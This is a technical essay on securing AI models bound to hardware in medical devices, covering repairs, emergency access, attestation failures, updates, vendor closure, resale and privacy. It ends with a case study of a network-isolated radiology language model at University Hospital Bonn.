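The hospital and the vendor both have to approve each enrolment because each protects against a different fraud. Without the vendor's approval, a hospital could enrol extra boards and run one licence on ten machines. A vendor acting only on a phone call could enrol a board for a thief posing as a technician.

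A board removed from a scanner after failing may still start on a repair bench. If its TPM still works, someone with a copy of the disk could use it to unseal the model without contacting any server, so revoking its certificate wouldn't help. The hospital should clear the TPM if it can, and otherwise keep or destroy the board.

The manufacturer has to prepare this procedure in advance. FDA recommends that applications explain how each credential is created, stored and transferred, including those that hospitals manage. The Medical Device Coordination Group says that changes to a device should always follow the manufacturer's published instructions, so the hospital's engineer shouldn't have to improvise a procedure.

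A spare board that the maker enrolled in advance would shorten the repair. It would have its own key and certificate, and the vendor would list it as inactive. When the engineer activated it, the vendor's server would suspend the old board, so the hospital would never have two active licences. Advance enrolment particularly suits PUFs because they have to be enrolled somewhere secure, which a hospital equipment room may not be.

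A spare can also go out of date. If its certificate lasts 90 days and it spends four months in a cupboard, it will fail when the hospital needs it. Its software and sealed keys have to match the current model too, so someone has to start the spare regularly, install updates and check that it can decrypt the model.

### Emergency access

The Medical Device Coordination Group warns that overly strict security can harm patients. It gives the example of an implanted cardiac device, which normally needs strong protection, but medical staff must be able to access it without restrictions in an emergency.

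Hospitals often handle emergencies with an override that lets a doctor open a restricted record and logs the access. This works when software controls access, because the software can allow exceptions, but an override can't decrypt a model on a machine that doesn't have the key. The vendor could give the hospital a spare copy of the key, but that copy would work on any computer, so the model would no longer be bound to a chip.

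A better emergency rule would relax only the chip identity check, which is the one the repair affected. For 24 hours after an approved emergency request, the vendor's server could accept one unlisted chip while still requiring a genuine attestation, approved software and the approved model, so the patient would still get an answer from the cleared model. The extra risk would be mainly to the vendor, because a thief might use the emergency route to steal the weights. A forger with an attestation key from any genuine chip of that type could also try this, so the vendor should confirm each request with a named person at the hospital.

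The AI service is easier to restore. If the hospital has a gateway that holds the provider's API key, the engineer can give the repaired scanner a temporary credential with a low daily limit, and the provider doesn't have to change anything.

An audit record of emergency access should show who asked for access, who approved it and why, when it began and ended, the identities of the old and new boards, the model's hash and every scan processed. FDA recommends storing security logs away from the device, which also stops someone from editing the record on the scanner. The scanner should mark each result as produced under emergency access. After re-enrolment, staff could process those scans again and compare the results.

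### Refusing service or continuing unverified

If the scanner refuses to run the model, a patient with a brain bleed may wait longer for a doctor to read the scan. If it continues unverified, an altered model may miss the bleed and the doctor may trust its answer. The balance depends on which check failed:

| Failed check | Possible innocent cause | Patient risk if the model stops | Patient risk if it continues |
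|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | New main board | Delayed or missed finding | Low if the software and model still pass |
| Software measurement | Update missing from the approved list | Delayed or missed finding | Altered software changes answers or leaks scans |
| Model hash | New model version missing from the approved list | Delayed or missed finding | The wrong model gives a false result |
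| No reply from the verifier | Network or server failure | Delays on many devices at once | A recent change goes unnoticed |

Let $q$ be the probability that a failed check means tampering, $H_t$ the harm a tampered model would do during the interruption, and $H_r$ the harm from having no model for that time. Refusing is safer if

$$q\,H_t > H_r$$

If using a tampered model would do 50 times as much harm as having no model, the hospital should refuse to run it once the probability of tampering exceeds 2%. The probability is probably lower than that when a chip mismatch appears just after a documented repair, but it may not be when the software has changed without explanation.

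In practice, nobody can estimate $q$ well. FDA says past data can't show how likely a security incident is, and recommends asking how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness. FDA also recommends assuming that an attacker controls the hospital's network and can block messages, which changes the answer for a verifier that doesn't reply. If a device skipped attestation whenever it got no reply, an attacker could disable the check by blocking messages between the device and the verifier.

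The maker can reduce the harm of refusing to run a model by limiting what a failed check turns off. The scanner should still take images when the model won't load, so a radiologist can read them unaided. Refusing to run would be dangerous for a device whose software controls treatment, because stopping it could injure the patient directly. FDA doesn't prescribe one response, but it asks makers to consider what happens after an authentication failure and to weigh benefits and risks before a security event interrupts normal functions.

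### When the verifier is down

One verifier may serve every scanner in a hospital, so a single failure could stop the model on all of them. The FDA asks makers to analyse events that could harm several patients at once. Its example is a group of bedside monitors that restart at the same time, when there are too few staff to watch the patients. The FDA also recommends that makers specify how well a device works when it cannot communicate, including during a long outage.

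Unlike a device that unseals its key locally, a server that needs a key from the vendor can't restart without a verifier. An enclave that already holds the key can keep running without one.

For other checks, the verifier can issue a signed result that remains valid for a fixed time. If each result lasts $T$ hours and the device renews it every $r$ hours, the device can keep working through any outage shorter than $T-r$ hours. But an attacker who alters the device just after a check could use the old result for up to $T$ hours. With 24-hour results renewed every four hours, the device can work through outages shorter than 20 hours, but an attacker could use an old result for up to 24 hours.

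The hospital could also run a second verifier in another building. Both verifiers would need current lists of revoked attestation keys, and a long outage at the chip maker could leave those lists out of date. The hospital should decide in advance how old a list it will accept.

### Approved updates that change the measurements

An approved model update changes the weights and so their hash. If the verifier's list contains only the old hash, every updated scanner will fail attestation. The maker can avoid this by adding the new hash before sending out the update, keeping both while hospitals install it, and removing the old one after the last scanner has been updated. Removing the old hash too early would lock out scanners that had been switched off or were awaiting repair, but leaving it on the list would let someone run a withdrawn model.

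Section 524B requires device makers to supply patches for critical vulnerabilities as soon as possible, so the verifier's list has to change just as quickly.

FDA says that changing an algorithm without changing the software's structure or connections is unlikely to affect cybersecurity, and it asks for less security documentation in that case. Such a change would still affect verification, because changing even one model weight produces a completely different hash. By contrast, adding attestation to an existing scanner would probably be the kind of change that FDA examines closely, because it would alter how the device authenticates itself.

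The proposed EU reform could make some updates more predictable. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) reports that a manufacturer and its notified body, the organisation that certifies the device, could agree on a change control plan under which only some changes would need prior approval. A verifier's list of accepted hashes could follow the same plan, but someone would still have to confirm that each new hash belongs to a permitted version.

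A hospital may need the old model back, for example if the new one misses more tumours. FDA advises against downgrades unless they are absolutely necessary for safety, and suggests that the maker sign new metadata to authorise one. The maker could reissue the old weights under a new version number and put their hash back on the list. Boot software is harder to restore on a computer like Orin if it has already burned a higher minimum version into its fuses.

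### A vendor that closes

If the vendor goes out of business and its servers shut down, a device that must renew its permission daily will lose its model within a day. A device that unseals its key locally could run for years, but it would get no patches and would lose the model permanently if its main board failed.

The FDA recommends that device makers plan for the possibility that a supplier will close or stop supporting a product, and suggests modular designs that make suppliers easier to replace. It also mentions source code escrow, in which an independent party keeps a copy of the code.

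Source code alone wouldn't be enough to maintain a hardware-bound device. Another company could fix and compile the software, but the device would reject it without a valid signature. The escrow agent would also need the model's decryption key, the verifier's list of approved hashes and a signing key. On a Thor computer, whose fuses cover 16 signing keys, the maker could deposit one of the private keys. The agent would then become a target for thieves, who could use the key to sign malicious boot software.

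Even with these arrangements, someone has to maintain the device. FDA warns that security risks can grow after support ends and says the maker should have a process for transferring those risks to users. A hospital might reasonably keep an unsupported scanner but disconnect it from the network and stop using its AI model.

### Resale and disposal

A hospital that sells a scanner has to remove patient data and end the machine's access to models and services. The FDA recommends that manufacturers include instructions for this in the device's labelling, and the Medical Device Coordination Group expects hospitals to follow them.

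When a hospital sells a machine, deleting the model's files isn't enough if someone has a backup. Clearing the TPM makes sealed keys unrecoverable, so a backup of the encrypted weights becomes useless on that machine. But deleting a PUF's helper data doesn't change the memory cells, so anyone with the chip and a copy of the helper data could regenerate the old key. The hospital must therefore have the certificate revoked before the sale, and the vendor must remove the chip from its list.

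The buyer then needs a new enrolment under its own name. If the vendor refuses, the scanner may still take images, but its AI model won't run. Hardware binding gives vendors power over the second-hand market and independent repair companies. The FDA says security controls should not be intended to keep users from their device data, but this doesn't require a vendor to license its model to a new owner.

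### Permanent identifiers at home

A permanent identifier in a home heart monitor can identify a patient, whereas one in a hospital scanner mainly identifies the hospital's equipment. If the monitor presents the same certificate each time it connects, the service can link those connections for years. Network addresses may also show roughly where the patient lives and when they travel.

Other people on the network may see the certificate too. In TLS 1.2, a device normally sends its certificate before encryption begins. If the certificate names the manufacturer of a cardiac monitor, it may reveal something about the patient's health. TLS 1.3 encrypts the certificate, although the service can still read it.

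A TPM can reduce the tracking by creating a separate attestation key for each service, so two services can't match their records by comparing keys. The certificate authority can still link the keys if it records which TPM they came from. Some TPMs also support anonymous attestation, which proves that a chip is genuine without showing which one it is. That suits a service that accepts any genuine device, but not a vendor that wants to bind a model to one chip or set a daily limit for each monitor.

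The FDA's guidance leaves the protection of health information to other laws, such as HIPAA, the US health privacy law. A device maker could therefore follow the guidance on authentication and still have a privacy problem.

### A hospital language model protected by isolation

University Hospital Bonn in Germany protects a language model with network isolation. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* describes the service, which now handles identifiable patient data across the hospital, but does not mention hardware attestation. The server's eight NVIDIA A100 graphics processors predate the H100, NVIDIA's first graphics processor with a trusted execution environment (TEE).

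The server has three network zones. The first accepts connections only from the hospital's internal network. The second contains the chat program and the model and has no route to the outside. The third is optional and connects at fixed addresses to specific hospital systems, such as the one that checks staff logins. Firewall rules on the host enforce these limits, and automated tests check them. If a forbidden outgoing connection becomes possible, the system shuts down the affected programs.

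Bonn thus chose to refuse service when its main protection fails. Doctors can tolerate that because the model helps with text and doesn't make clinical decisions on its own, so they can write the report themselves if it stops.

Approval also depended on organizational conditions. The data protection officer limited chat storage to 30 days, and the information security officer required a live audit. The works council, which represents employees, required that use remain voluntary and barred the hospital from collecting statistics to monitor staff. Employees must complete a course on AI before they can log in.

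Twenty-two radiologists tried the service for a week in July 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. They could use ten prepared prompts for tasks such as correcting or translating reports. Their median rating for stability was 10 out of 10, and the monitoring detected no outside connections. The load was light, with at most 40 requests in an hour and two at once, so the pilot is little evidence of how the system would cope with thousands of users.

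The radiologists reported serious errors more often when the model had to write something new. Of the 16 who used it to draft conclusions from findings, three saw at least one error that could have harmed a patient if left uncorrected. Two of the 18 who used it to correct reports also saw such an error. Users rated translation highest for quality and reported no such errors, but only two people tried it. These figures are self-reported, and no independent panel checked the model's answers.

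Bonn had less need for attestation than many hospitals. It controls the server and uses a model with public weights, so no vendor needs proof that the hospital won't copy them. Isolation also protects patient data from some malicious software, because stolen data is hard to send out. But it doesn't reveal whether someone has replaced the model, and an altered model could omit a tumour from a draft conclusion without sending anything over the network. Hashing the weights at each start would usually detect the change.
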